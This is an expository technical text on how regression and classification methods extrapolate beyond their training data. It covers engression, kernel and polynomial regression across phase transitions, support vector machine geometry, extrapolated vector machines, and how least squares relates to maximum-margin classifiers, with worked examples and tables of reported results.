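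These figures assume that the data provide only the value of the function at each training input. Shen and Meinshausen show that noise can also provide information about the function beyond those inputs. In the usual regression model, Y = g(X) + η, the noise η shifts the output. As *Progression* (2024) explains, the outputs at an input x then contain information about g only at x. Shen and Meinshausen study the model Y = g(X + η), in which the noise shifts the input before g acts on it. If the largest training input is 2 and its noise is 1, the output is g(3), the value of g at a point beyond the training inputs.

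The noise is not observable, but the distribution of outputs can be used instead. Let g be increasing and let η have median 0. The median output at x is then g(x), and the 90th percentile of the outputs is g(x + q), where q is the 90th percentile of the noise. If the 90th percentile at x = 0 equals the median at x = 1, then q = 1, and the 90th percentile at x = 2 is g(3), even though no training input is larger than 2.

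Engression, the method of Shen and Meinshausen, therefore fits the entire distribution of outputs at each input. It trains a neural network g(x, e), where e is a random number, so that different draws of e give different possible outputs. The training loss is the average of

|Y − g(X, e)| − ½|g(X, e) − g(X, e′)|,

with e and e′ drawn independently. The first term is small if the simulated outputs are close to the observed one, and the second rewards variation among them. Together they are smallest when the simulated and true distributions agree.

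Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with unlimited data, engression recovers g exactly up to x_max + η_max, where x_max is the largest training input and η_max is the largest possible size of the noise. More noise therefore extends the range of reliable predictions. The proof assumes that the noise is added to the input before g is applied, is symmetrically distributed and is independent of the input. It also assumes that g is strictly monotone, twice differentiable and nonlinear. Under the same conditions, a least-squares fit to the mean alone has infinite extrapolation uncertainty.

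In simulations with four functions, the training inputs went up to 2 and the noise was mostly between −2 and 2. Over 20 repetitions, the engression estimates of the median nearly coincided up to about x = 4, as the theory predicts, and then began to spread. The estimates from ordinary regression with the same network architecture spread widely immediately beyond the training data.

Shen and Meinshausen also tested 590 configurations of real data. They took pairs of variables from fields such as climate science and public health, cut the data at a quantile of the predictor, trained on one side and tested on the other. Averaged over its settings, engression's squared error was more than 30% above that of the best method in 14% of configurations. The same was true of linear least squares in 34%, least squares with neural networks in 60% and a type of random forest in 62%. Choosing the settings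 by cross-validation, which tests them on held-out training data, lowered the figure to 41% for neural least squares and 12% for engression. Straight lines did better than neural least squares and the forest, which suggests that many of these relations were close to linear beyond the cut. The test inputs began at the edge of the training data, so the experiment gives little evidence about inputs farther away.

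If the noise enters after g is applied, engression has no such guarantee. For a quadratic relation with this kind of noise and data at only two inputs, Shen and Meinshausen find that engression approaches a straight line through the two mean outputs. They consider this a useful fallback, because fitting a quadratic by least squares could return any parabola through those means.

The data cannot confirm the model Y = g(X + η) beyond the last input, though they can sometimes rule it out, for example if g is clearly curved but the spread of the outputs is the same everywhere. Suppose that Y = exp(X + η) in the training data, where the inputs go up to 2. Y is then its median, exp(X), multiplied by a random factor, exp(η). If the median stops rising at X = 2 while the random factor stays the same, the training data look identical, but the median at X = 3 is 7.4 instead of the 20.1 that engression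 would predict.

### Predictions on the far side of a phase transition

The other way to make extrapolation possible is to restrict the function and accept that the restriction may be only approximately true. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, tested this on physical systems that change character at a critical value of some parameter. One is a simplified magnet with the free energy

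f(T, m) = ½(1 − T_c/T)m² + (1/12)(T_c/T)³m⁴ + constant,

where T is the temperature, m the magnetisation and T_c = 1.5. The magnet settles at the m with the lowest energy. Above T_c this is m = 0. Below T_c the coefficient of m² is negative, and the energy has two minima on either side of zero. Wei and colleagues trained on temperatures between 2 and 3 and tested on temperatures between 1 and 2, so the training data contained no example with two minima. The energy itself changes smoothly with temperature, however, and a polynomial that captures the falling coefficient of m² can follow it through zero.

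They applied the same design to a mixture of two fluids, an electron interacting with vibrations in a crystal (a polaron), a fluid heated from below, and laboratory measurements of a superconductor. The methods were polynomial ridge regression, random Fourier features (which approximate a kernel by a finite sum of cosines), Gaussian processes, and a standard neural network, all trained on samples of 2,000 points. The table gives the mean absolute error in the test region as a percentage of the standard deviation of the true values there.

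| System | Polynomial | Fourier features | Gaussian process | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 28.8 |
| Fluid mixture | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 36.5 |
| Polaron | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 39.5 |
| Heated fluid | 11.2 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Superconductor | 11.9 | 12.0 | 5.4 | 23.1 |

The neural network did best on the heated fluid, where the true temperature profile stops changing beyond the transition and the network's output also levelled off. Its estimate of the critical point was still off by 10.8%, compared with 2.1% to 5.0% for the other methods.

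The kernel methods succeeded even though Gaussian kernels return to the prior mean away from the data. In the fluid mixture, the length scale chosen for the Fourier features was 7.2 standard deviations of the training temperatures, while the test region ended only about 3.5 standard deviations past the data, so the predictions had hardly begun to return to the prior mean. For the magnet, the selection procedure chose a Gaussian kernel multiplied by three linear ones, which allows the predictions to keep growing.

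Wei and colleagues also derive a bound on the error that requires no outputs from the test region. Suppose the error of the fitted function is a linear combination wᵀφ(x) of known features φ(x), such as all powers up to some degree. Its mean square is wᵀBw over the training region and wᵀAw over the test region, where B and A are the averages of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the two regions. The mean square error over the test region is then at most λ times that over the training region, where λ is the largest value for which Aw = λBw has a nonzero solution w.

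For a training region from −1 to 1 and a test region from 2 to 3, λ is about 20 for straight lines and 448 for quadratics. If the mean squared error is 0.01 in the training region, it is therefore at most 0.2 in the test region for lines and 4.5 for quadratics.

Older bounds use only the sizes of the regions. For the polynomial of degree 8 that Wei and colleagues fitted to the magnet, one such bound allows the mean squared error to grow by a factor of 2⁸¹, or about 2 × 10²⁴. The new bound was many orders of magnitude smaller and still exceeded the observed ratio in all five systems.

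In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues kept the test region fixed and moved the training region away from the transition, leaving a gap of up to 2.5 temperature units for the magnet. The bound, and in most cases the observed ratio, grew roughly as a power of the distance to the transition. The theory predicts at most power-law growth for polynomials of fixed degree, since Tₙ(x) is roughly proportional to xⁿ far from the data. For Fourier features, the ratio also has an upper limit that does not depend on distance, because cosines are bounded. This limit can be very large, but the observed ratio leveled off for the polaron.

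Two simpler ways of estimating the error gave values that were too low. The Gaussian process's variance was about a tenth of the actual squared error below the magnet's transition and about a fifth for the superconductor, although it was larger where the errors were larger. The other way was to measure a few outputs in the test region. For the magnet, estimates from twenty such measurements were less than half the true error more often than not.

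The new bound is valid only if the error belongs to the assumed family. Wei and colleagues say that this holds exactly for the magnet and approximately for the other four systems. But the magnet's energy contains the terms T_c/T and (T_c/T)³, which no polynomial in T can match exactly, so for polynomials the condition is only approximate there too. The choice of family also relied on knowledge of physics from outside the training data. For the polaron, Wei and colleagues fixed the degree at 4 because the energy is symmetric in momentum and its minimum is known to move away from zero continuously at the transition, and 4 is the lowest even degree that allows this. The training data came only from the side of the transition where the minimum is still at zero, so they did not show this movement.

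## How a support vector machine divides the input space

If one straight line separates two classes of training points, many other lines do too, and they classify some other inputs differently. Suppose class −1 consists of (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and class +1 of (3, 3), (6, 4) and (4, 6). The lines x₁ = 2.5, x₂ = 2.5 and x₁ + x₂ = 4 all separate the classes, but at (10, −10) the first line gives +1 and the other two give −1. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the separating line, or in higher dimensions the separating hyperplane, that is farthest from the nearest training point.

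### The hard-margin machine

The score of a linear classifier is f(x) = w·x + b, where the vector w is perpendicular to the decision boundary. Moving a distance t from the boundary in the direction of w raises the score from 0 to t‖w‖, so a point with score f(x) is at distance |f(x)|/‖w‖ from the boundary. If all training points are on the correct side, the geometric margin is therefore the smallest signed margin yᵢf(xᵢ) divided by ‖w‖.

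Since rescaling the score does not move the boundary, we can multiply w and b by whatever positive number makes the smallest signed margin equal to 1, and the geometric margin is then 1/‖w‖. Maximising it means finding the shortest possible w:

minimise ½‖w‖²  subject to  yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training point.

At the solution, at least one signed margin is exactly 1, because if all of them were larger, we could shrink w and b slightly and still satisfy every constraint. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) uses "margin" for the full width of the empty strip between the classes, which is 2/‖w‖.

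In the example, the solution is w = (½, ½) and b = −2, so the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 4. The signed margin is 1 at (3, 3), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It is 2 at (0, 0) and 3 at the other two points. The geometric margin is 1.41, compared with 0.5 for each of the other two lines.

### The dual problem and the support vectors

To solve the problem, we attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint and form the Lagrangian

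L = ½‖w‖² − Σ αᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1],

where the sum runs over the training points. Setting its derivatives with respect to w and b to zero gives

w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ  and  Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

Substituting these into L leaves the dual problem, which contains only the multipliers:

maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ)  subject to  αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

The training inputs appear here only in the dot products xᵢ·xⱼ. Replacing these dot products with a kernel produces curved boundaries with no other change to the algorithm.

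At the solution, αᵢ[yᵢf(xᵢ) − 1] = 0 for every training point. A point with a signed margin above 1 therefore has αᵢ = 0, so it drops out of the formula for w. The points with αᵢ > 0 are the support vectors, and b equals yᵢ − w·xᵢ for any one of them. In the example, α is 1/4 for (3, 3), 1/8 for both (2, 0) and (0, 2), and zero for the rest.

The boundary would not change if the other three points were deleted, or if they were moved but kept signed margins of 1 or more. For example, moving (6, 4) to (50, −40) would leave its score at 3 and the boundary unchanged, but it would change a least-squares fit to the labels.

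The support vectors, in contrast, can strongly influence the classifier. *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (2026) points out that a single outlier may change the classifier completely. For data with far more dimensions than examples, it also derives a sharp threshold past which no genuine example in a contaminated class is a support vector.

### The nearest points of the two convex hulls

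Let p in the convex hull of class +1 and q in the convex hull of class −1 be the two points closest to each other. The maximum-margin boundary is also the hyperplane that bisects the segment from q to p at a right angle.

To prove this, let D > 0 be the distance between p and q. Any separating hyperplane with geometric margin γ can be written as u·x + c = 0 with u of length 1. All training points of class +1 satisfy u·x + c ≥ γ. Every weighted average of them does too, so u·p + c ≥ γ. Similarly, u·q + c ≤ −γ. Subtracting gives u·(p − q) ≥ 2γ. Since u has length 1, the left side is at most D, so no separating hyperplane has a margin larger than D/2.

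It remains to show that the bisecting hyperplane achieves this margin. Let u = (p − q)/D, and suppose some point x in the hull of class +1 had u·x < u·p. The points p + t(x − p), with t between 0 and 1, also belong to that hull, and their squared distance from q is

D² + 2tD·u·(x − p) + t²‖x − p‖².

The middle term is negative, and for small t it outweighs the last one, so these points would be closer to q than p is, which contradicts the choice of p. All of class +1 therefore lies on the far side of p, and by the same argument all of class −1 lies on the far side of q. Every training point is then at least D/2 from the bisecting hyperplane.

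In the example, the nearest points are p = (3, 3) and q = (1, 1), which is halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2). They are 2.83 apart, twice the geometric margin. Dividing each multiplier by the total for its class gives the weights that form these points, which are 1 for (3, 3) and ½ each for (2, 0) and (0, 2). Bennett and Campbell (2000), in *Support Vector Machines*, explain that this match occurs because finding the nearest points is the dual problem in a different scale.

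### The soft margin and reduced convex hulls

If the two hulls overlap, no hyperplane separates the classes and the hard-margin problem has no solution. The soft-margin SVM allows violations at a price:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ  subject to  yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which point i's signed margin falls short of 1. A misclassified point has a slack above 1, so the total slack is at least the number of training errors. The only change to the dual problem is that no αᵢ may exceed C.

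Geometrically, this cap corresponds to a limit μ on the weight of each point in a weighted average of a class's points. The averages that stay within the limit form the reduced convex hull of the class. Bern and Eppstein (2001), in *Optimization Over Zonotopes and Training Support Vector Machines*, illustrate this with three points. The reduced hull is the whole triangle for μ = 1, only the centre of gravity for μ = 1/3, and empty for smaller μ. Bennett and Bredensteiner (2000), in *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers*, prove that the soft-margin SVM is equivalent to finding the nearest points of the reduced hulls of the two classes, for a suitable match between C and μ.

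With μ = ½ in the example, the nearest points become (4, 4) and (1, 1), and the halfway boundary moves from x₁ + x₂ = 4 to x₁ + x₂ = 5. The point (3, 3), which alone determined the position of its class before, now contributes only half of the weight. Bern and Eppstein suggest μ = 1/9 for a user who expects at most four outliers. At least nine points must then share the weight, so most of the support vectors are not outliers.

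The soft-margin problem and the reduced-hull problem give the same direction for w, but not always the same offset b. Crisp and Burges (1999), in *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers*, show that the usual soft margin does not always put the boundary halfway between the reduced hulls, because it chooses b to minimise the total slack. They suggest choosing b separately, for example by searching for the value with the fewest training errors.

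The direction of w can also change with μ. If the two classes have the same number of points, the smallest usable μ shrinks each hull to the class mean, and w then points from one mean to the other. The choice of μ can therefore change the predicted class of inputs far from the data, even if it barely affects the training error.

### Why a large margin was thought to help

Bennett and Campbell give two intuitive reasons to prefer a large margin. Small changes to the training points do not cause errors, and a wide strip fits between the classes in fewer positions than a narrow one, so the classifier is less able to fit accidental patterns.

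Burges quantifies the second reason with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Hyperplanes in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1. If the strip between the classes must be at least M wide and the data lie in a ball of diameter D, the VC dimension is at most min(⌈D²/M²⌉, d) + 1. When D = 5M, the VC dimension is at most 26, however large d is.

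This calculation uses what Burges calls gap-tolerant classifiers, which are not quite SVMs. They assign classes only to points that are inside the ball and outside the strip. All other points count as correct by definition, so the argument does not cover distant inputs. Burges says the argument is not a rigorous explanation of why SVMs work. In his experiment with handwritten digits, the resulting bound was about a hundred times the measured test error, although both were lowest at the same kernel width.

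Later work proved bounds for SVMs themselves. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Sharp margin-based generalization bounds for realizable SVM*, consider hard-margin SVMs whose boundary passes through the origin. If the n training examples are separable, then except with probability δ,

probability of error on a new example ≤ (c/n)·(r²/γ² + log(1/δ)),

where r is the largest distance of a training input from the origin, γ is the geometric margin and c is a universal constant. The number of dimensions does not appear. Doubling all the inputs doubles both r and γ and leaves the bound unchanged.

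An older theorem of Vladimir Vapnik, which Burges quotes, has no unknown constant but bounds only the average error over many training sets. If r/γ is always 5 and there are 1,000 training examples, the average error is at most 25/1,000, or 2.5%. *Near-Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Support Vector Machines* (Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen, 2020) shows that in the worst case no learning algorithm can improve on r²/(γ²n) by more than a constant factor. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) covers the case in which some training points have margins smaller than γ. The bound then includes the fraction of such points.

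All these bounds assume that the new example comes from the same distribution as the training examples. They cover inputs outside the convex hull if that distribution produces them, but they do not limit the error in regions where it produces no examples.

Raginsky and Recht derive an inequality for maximum-margin classifiers that requires no probability distribution, but it concerns only the errors on training examples left out one at a time. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) notes that methods for adapting to a changed test distribution need samples from the new distribution and so cannot help in regions without data.

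### The boundary outside the hulls

The segment between the nearest points p and q lies inside the convex hull of the whole training set. Maximising the margin therefore determines how the boundary divides the gap between the classes, which is a question of interpolation. Beyond the data, the boundary continues as the same hyperplane, so the classifier assigns an infinite half-space to each class.

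The score in these half-spaces is the distance from the boundary, measured in units of the geometric margin. In the example, the point (100, 100) has a score of 98, which the logistic conversion from the first section turns into a probability that a computer would round to 1. The point (100, −98) is about 139 away from the nearest training point, but its score is −1, the same as at the support vector (2, 0). The score therefore does not measure how far an input is from the data. In least squares, the standard error grows with that distance, but the hard-margin problem has no noise model from which to calculate one.

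The objective has no term for inputs outside the hulls, and the constraints contain only the training points, so ‖w‖² affects distant inputs only indirectly. Since ‖w‖ is the slope of the score, the SVM has the flattest score of all linear classifiers that satisfy the constraints. The multipliers of the two classes have equal sums, so w is a combination of differences between training points. As in minimum-norm least squares, the score is therefore constant in directions that the training data leave out. For the SVM, these are the directions perpendicular to the affine hull of the training set, the smallest flat that contains all the points. For example, if a pixel has the same value in all training images, its weight is zero and changing it in a new image does not affect the score.

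The SVM boundary x₁ + x₂ = 4 and the alternative line x₁ = 2.5 classify inputs differently in two opposite wedges, which meet where the lines cross at (2.5, 1.5) and widen without limit. SVM training selects between the lines by their distances from (3, 3), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the selected line also determines the class of inputs thousands of units away.

### Haffner's extrapolated vector machines

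Haffner (2001), in *Escaping the Convex Hull with Extrapolated Vector Machines*, argues that the widest margin can be the wrong choice even close to the data. In the paper's opening figure, a different line has a smaller margin, but he says most observers would expect it to generalise better because it allows for where further examples of each class are likely to appear.

The same problem occurs in a small example. Let class −1 consist of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and class +1 of (4, 2), (5, 2) and (6, 2), so each class lies on a horizontal line. The nearest points are (2, 0) and (4, 2), and the SVM boundary is again x₁ + x₂ = 4, with a margin of 1.41. The horizontal line x₂ = 1 has a margin of only 1. But if new points of each class continue along its line, x₂ = 1 classifies them all correctly, while the SVM misclassifies a class −1 point at (5, 0) and a class +1 point at (1, 2).

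Haffner's extrapolated vector machine (XVM) applies the margin constraint to extrapolated points as well as to the training points. For any two points xᵢ and xⱼ of the same class, it extends the segment between them at both ends by η times its length, and requires the whole extended segment to be on the correct side of the margin. Checking the end points (1 + η)xᵢ − ηxⱼ is enough. An SVM is the special case η = 0.

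With η = ½, the segment of class −1 in the example extends from x₁ = −1 to 3, and that of class +1 extends from 3 to 7. The nearest points of the two segments are now (3, 0) and (3, 2), so the boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 1.

Haffner shows that the method maximises

(gap between the classes) − η·(width of class +1 + width of class −1),

where all three lengths are measured along w. The points farthest from the boundary therefore matter too, and they form a second set of support vectors.

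He tested the method on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. In one setup, he trained a classifier for each digit to distinguish it from the other nine. In the other, he trained a classifier for each pair of digits and combined their votes. The table gives the number of test errors with polynomial kernels and η = 1. For the first setup, he stopped training at several points, and the table shows the best result.

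| Degree of kernel | SVM, per digit | XVM, per digit | SVM, per pair | XVM, per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 132 | 111 | 138 | 117 |
| 4 | 117 | 103 | 135 | 110 |
| 5 | 119 | 106 | 191 | 114 |

The 103 errors, about 1%, were the fewest reported at the time for any method without built-in knowledge that the inputs were images. The XVM needed about four times as many support vectors for this result, 43,132 instead of 11,807. Choosing the stopping point by test errors also makes the figure of 103 slightly optimistic. A stopping rule that doesn't use test errors gave 107 errors, ten fewer than the best SVM. On this test set, ten errors is about the smallest difference that researchers treat as statistically significant.

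The improvement was larger for pairs of digits. Haffner suggests that extrapolation may be undesirable when one class is a mixture of nine digits, since a line from a 3 through a 7 does not necessarily lead to another digit. He found no significant improvement from a related method on text, forest and breast cancer data, where the best classifiers allow some margin violations.

*Relative Margin Machines* (Shivaswamy and Jebara, 2008) presents a similar method, motivated by the fact that an SVM depends on the units of its inputs. If x₁ in the example with two horizontal lines is converted from centimetres to millimetres, the SVM boundary becomes almost vertical, and points of class −1 on their line are misclassified from about x₁ = 3 cm onward instead of 4 cm. Shivaswamy and Jebara therefore add the constraint that no training score may exceed a limit B in absolute value, which balances the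 margin against the spread of the data. On the full MNIST set, with a classifier for each pair of digits, this reduced the errors from 156 to 130 for a kernel of degree 4, but only from 536 to 521 for a linear one. Their longer paper, *Maximum Relative Margin and Data-Dependent Regularization* (2010), also derives error bounds for the method, which Haffner did not have.

The MNIST test images come from the same source as the training images, so these experiments measure how well the methods classify new examples of the same kind. Neither method changes how the classifier behaves much farther from the training data. With a linear kernel, both still produce a flat boundary and a score that grows without limit. The extrapolated points in Haffner's constraints extend past the training points by at most η times the width of a class.

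## Least squares and maximum margin on the same labelled data

Least squares can also classify points if the class labels −1 and +1 are the outputs and the fitted line or plane gives the score. Trained on the same points, this classifier and a support vector machine can divide the input space quite differently.

### A distant point on the correct side

Suppose there is one input variable, with points at −2 and −1 labelled −1, and points at 1, 2 and 30 labelled +1. The nearest points of the two classes are −1 and 1, so the SVM's score is f(x) = x and its boundary is at 0. The least-squares line is 0.0411x − 0.0466, which puts the boundary at 1.13 and misclassifies the point at 1.

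Without the point at 30, least squares would give the score 0.6x and the same boundary as the SVM. At x = 30 this score is 18, which gives the correct class but a squared error of 17² = 289. A much flatter line lowers the total squared error over the five points from 289.4 to 3.6, of which the point at 30 contributes only 0.03. That point has a leverage of 0.99, so the fitted line has to pass close to it.

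Since y² = 1 for both labels, the squared error can be written in terms of the signed margin:

(y − f(x))² = (1 − y·f(x))².

The squared loss is smallest when the signed margin is 1, and it grows in both directions. A signed margin of 18 gives the same loss as one of −16. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto, which code the target class as 1, note that squared loss penalises a prediction of 10 more than a prediction of 0. Slides from UCSD describe the boundary as moving to avoid being "too correct". The SVM has no such penalty, because its constraints only require signed margins of at least 1. The logistic loss at a signed margin of 18 is about 0.00000002.

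If the distant point is at t instead of 30, the least-squares boundary is at

(1.2t − 2)/(0.8t + 6).

The least-squares boundary reaches the training point at 1 when t = 20 and approaches 1.5 as t grows, while the SVM boundary stays at 0 for every t of 1 or more. The least-squares error is another case of a model with the wrong form, because the labels stay at +1 however large x becomes and a sloping straight line cannot level off.

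The SVM is more sensitive than least squares to points near the boundary. Suppose we remove the point at 30, and a measurement error shifts the point at 1 to −0.5. The SVM boundary moves from 0 to −0.75, while the least-squares boundary moves only to −0.375.

### Two boundaries that fit every label

The two methods can also disagree when neither makes a training error. Suppose class +1 contains (1, 0) and (3, 4), and class −1 contains (−1, 0) and (−3, −4). The SVM score is x₁, with a geometric margin of 1. Least squares gives x₁ − x₂/2, which equals the label at all four points. Its weight vector has length 1.118, so its geometric margin is 1/1.118 = 0.894.

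| Point | Label | SVM score | Least-squares score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 4) | +1 | 3 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| (−1, −4) | new | −1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 4) | new | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The boundaries x₁ = 0 and x₁ = x₂/2 cross at the origin, and the methods disagree in the two opposite wedges between these lines. Each wedge is 2 units wide where |x₂| = 4 and 200 units wide where |x₂| = 400. Together the wedges contain about 15% of all directions from the origin. A small part of them lies inside the convex hull of the training set and covers one-eighth of the hull's area.

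We cannot choose between these boundaries by training accuracy. The nearest training point to (−1, −4) is (−3, −4), whose label of −1 supports the SVM's prediction. But (−1, −4) also lies on the line through (1, 0) and (3, 4). If class +1 extends along that line in both directions, the least-squares prediction of +1 is correct.

### Affine hulls and convex hulls

The affine hull of a class is the set of all sums a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ over its training points whose weights add up to one. Unlike in the convex hull, the weights may be negative, so the affine hull extends indefinitely past the training points. In the example, the affine hulls are two parallel lines, and the convex hulls are segments of those lines.

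Suppose a score f(x) = w·x + b fits every label exactly. At any point in the affine hull of class +1,

f(a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ) = a₁f(x₁) + … + aₘf(xₘ) = a₁ + … + aₘ = 1,

where the first step is valid because the weights add up to one. The whole affine hull of class +1 therefore has a score of 1, and the whole affine hull of class −1 has a score of −1. Both are at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary. If several exact fits exist, minimum-norm least squares with a free intercept chooses the shortest w (the intercept b does not count toward the length), so it chooses the exact fit with the largest margin between the affine hulls.

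The minimum-norm exact fit separates the affine hulls of the two classes by the largest possible margin. A linear score that changes along a line is zero somewhere on it, so the score of any hyperplane that separates the hulls with a positive margin must be constant on each of them. We can move that hyperplane halfway between the hulls without reducing its margin, then rescale its score so that the two constants are 1 and −1. This gives an exact fit, and the minimum-norm fit has at least as large a margin.

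*Hyperdisk Based Large Margin Classifier* (Cevikalp and Triggs, 2012) also says that the maximum-margin classifier for affine hulls is the same as least-squares regression on the labels. The SVM instead requires training points to score at least 1 in class +1 and at most −1 in class −1. These inequalities then hold throughout each class's convex hull, but not necessarily beyond it. Since each convex hull lies inside the corresponding affine hull, the SVM's margin is at least as large as the margin between the affine hulls.

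*Large Margin Classifiers Based on Affine Hulls* (Cevikalp, Triggs and colleagues, 2010) gives w, up to scale, as the difference between the class means after removing every component along a direction in which either class varies. In the example, the difference between the means is (4, 4) and both classes vary along (1, 2). Removing the component (2.4, 4.8) leaves (1.6, −0.8), which is proportional to (1, −½). Least squares thus assumes that variation already seen within a class carries no information about the label, no matter how far it continues beyond the training data.

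An exact fit exists only if the affine hulls of the two classes do not meet. For n points in general position, this requires at least n − 1 input variables. In the first example, the affine hull of each class is the whole number line, so least squares could not fit every label exactly.

*Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) proves that the hard-margin SVM direction is always the maximal data piling direction of its support vectors alone. The maximal data piling direction projects each class onto a single point, with the two points as far apart as possible, and is also the direction of the exact minimum-norm least-squares fit. A hard-margin SVM is therefore a least-squares fit that leaves out the points beyond the margin. In both examples the support vectors are the two points closest to the boundary, and fitting least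 squares to those two points gives the SVM score.

### Which hull describes a class better

Haffner's extrapolated vector machine lies between least squares and the maximum-margin SVM. As its extension factor η grows, the extended class fills more of its affine hull. When the two classes lie on parallel horizontal lines, as in Haffner's case, least squares finds the horizontal boundary immediately. In the example with four points, η = 0.1 is enough to turn the SVM boundary into the least-squares one.

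Cevikalp and colleagues argue that an affine hull often describes a class better than a convex hull when there are many variables and few examples, because the class then usually extends well beyond the convex hull of its training points. In a test on face videos of 20 people, their affine-hull method identified 97.4% of the 39 test videos and a linear SVM identified 94.9%, a difference of one video. The difference grew to two videos when they added images of the wrong people to the training sets.

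On photographs of 40 people, affine hulls were only slightly more accurate, with 95.2% against 94.5% for seven training images per person and 99.62% against 99.58% for 20. Directions with little variation were discarded before the affine hulls were computed, so the method was not exactly a least-squares fit to the original pixels. On seven data sets with fewer variables, using Gaussian kernels, neither method was consistently better.

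An affine hull can also be far too large, since it is unbounded. Cevikalp and Triggs therefore intersect it with the smallest ball that contains the class's training points. The resulting hyperdisk allows a class to extend a limited distance beyond its convex hull.

### When every training point is a support vector

With enough input variables, the two hulls can give the same solution. If every training point is a support vector, every signed margin is exactly 1, so the SVM score equals the label at every training point. The SVM solution then satisfies the constraints of the minimum-norm least-squares problem, and the least-squares solution always satisfies those of the SVM. Both methods minimize the length of w, so they give the same w.

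This happens when the nearest points of the two affine hulls also lie in the convex hulls. They do not in the four-point example, where the affine hulls are closest at points such as (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.8, 0.4). The point (0.8, −0.4) has weights 1.1 on (1, 0) and −0.1 on (3, 4), and the negative weight puts it outside its class's convex hull.

Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, determine how many variables are needed for the two methods to coincide. They consider classifiers without an intercept, whose boundary passes through the origin. For these, Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, had proved that all the training examples are support vectors exactly when each one gets a signed margin below 1 from minimum-norm least squares fitted to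 the others. If the fit without an example gives it a margin above 1, including the example pulls its least-squares margin back down to 1, as with the point at 30, whereas the SVM allows margins above 1.

This condition also suggests where the threshold is. Suppose the inputs consist of d independent standard normal variables and the labels are unrelated to them. If d is much larger than n, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other and have squared lengths close to d. The squared length of the least-squares w is then about n/d, so the signed margin of an omitted example is roughly a normal variable with variance n/d. The largest of n such variables is about √(2 log n · n/d), where log is the natural logarithm. This is below 1 when

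d > 2n log n.

Ardeshir and colleagues prove that this is the correct threshold for such inputs. As the number of examples n grows, the probability that all of them are support vectors approaches 1 if the number of variables d is above 2n log n by a fixed percentage, and 0 if it is below by a fixed percentage. The threshold is about 920 variables for 100 examples and about 13,800 for 1,000. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST it is about 1.3 million, but each image has only 784 pixels.

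The simulations used six distributions of the inputs, including coin flips and a distribution with heavier tails than the normal. For each distribution, there were 400 data sets for every combination of n examples and d variables, up to 100 examples and 1,000 variables. The change occurred when d was close to 2n log n in all six, and a statistical test was consistent with a common threshold for large n. However, the input variables were always independent, unlike the pixels of an image.

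If the variances are unequal, the number of variables overstates the effective dimension. The guarantee from Hsu and colleagues uses the sum of the variances divided by the largest one. With one variable of variance 100 and 9,900 variables of variance 1, this ratio is only 100. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) extends the equivalence between the two solutions to kernel methods, where the effective dimension also depends on the kernel.

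Below the threshold, most examples can still be support vectors. Hsu and colleagues quote an approximation from statistical physics for the share that are, given normally distributed inputs and many more variables than examples. With ten times as many variables as examples, the approximation gives about 99.8%. About two of 1,000 examples would then not be support vectors, and least squares and maximum margin would give slightly different boundaries.

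The result also depends on measuring w by its Euclidean length. Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that if both methods instead minimise the sum of the absolute values of the weights, they coincide only at a much higher dimension. Their simulations do not rule out that this dimension grows exponentially with n.

### Classes with different means

Labels that are unrelated to the inputs are useful for the theory, but nobody would want to predict them. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, study two normally distributed classes with means η and −η. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, every training point is a support vector with high probability when

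d > 10n log n + n − 1  and  d > C·n·√(log(2n))·‖η‖,

where C is a constant.

The second condition excludes classes that are too far apart for the given number of variables, because the omitted example's expected signed margin gets closer to 1 as the class means move apart, and noise then pushes it above 1 more easily. In simulations with 1,500 variables and up to 150 examples, larger values of ‖η‖ produced fewer support vectors. For 100 examples, the first condition requires about 4,700 variables, five times the threshold for unrelated labels, so the factor of 10 is probably larger than necessary.

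In another simulation, n stayed at 50 while the number of variables grew, each carrying some information about the class. The test errors of both methods fell toward zero and were almost identical throughout, although the SVM was slightly better with few variables. The methods can therefore perform similarly on new examples from the same distribution before their boundaries coincide exactly.

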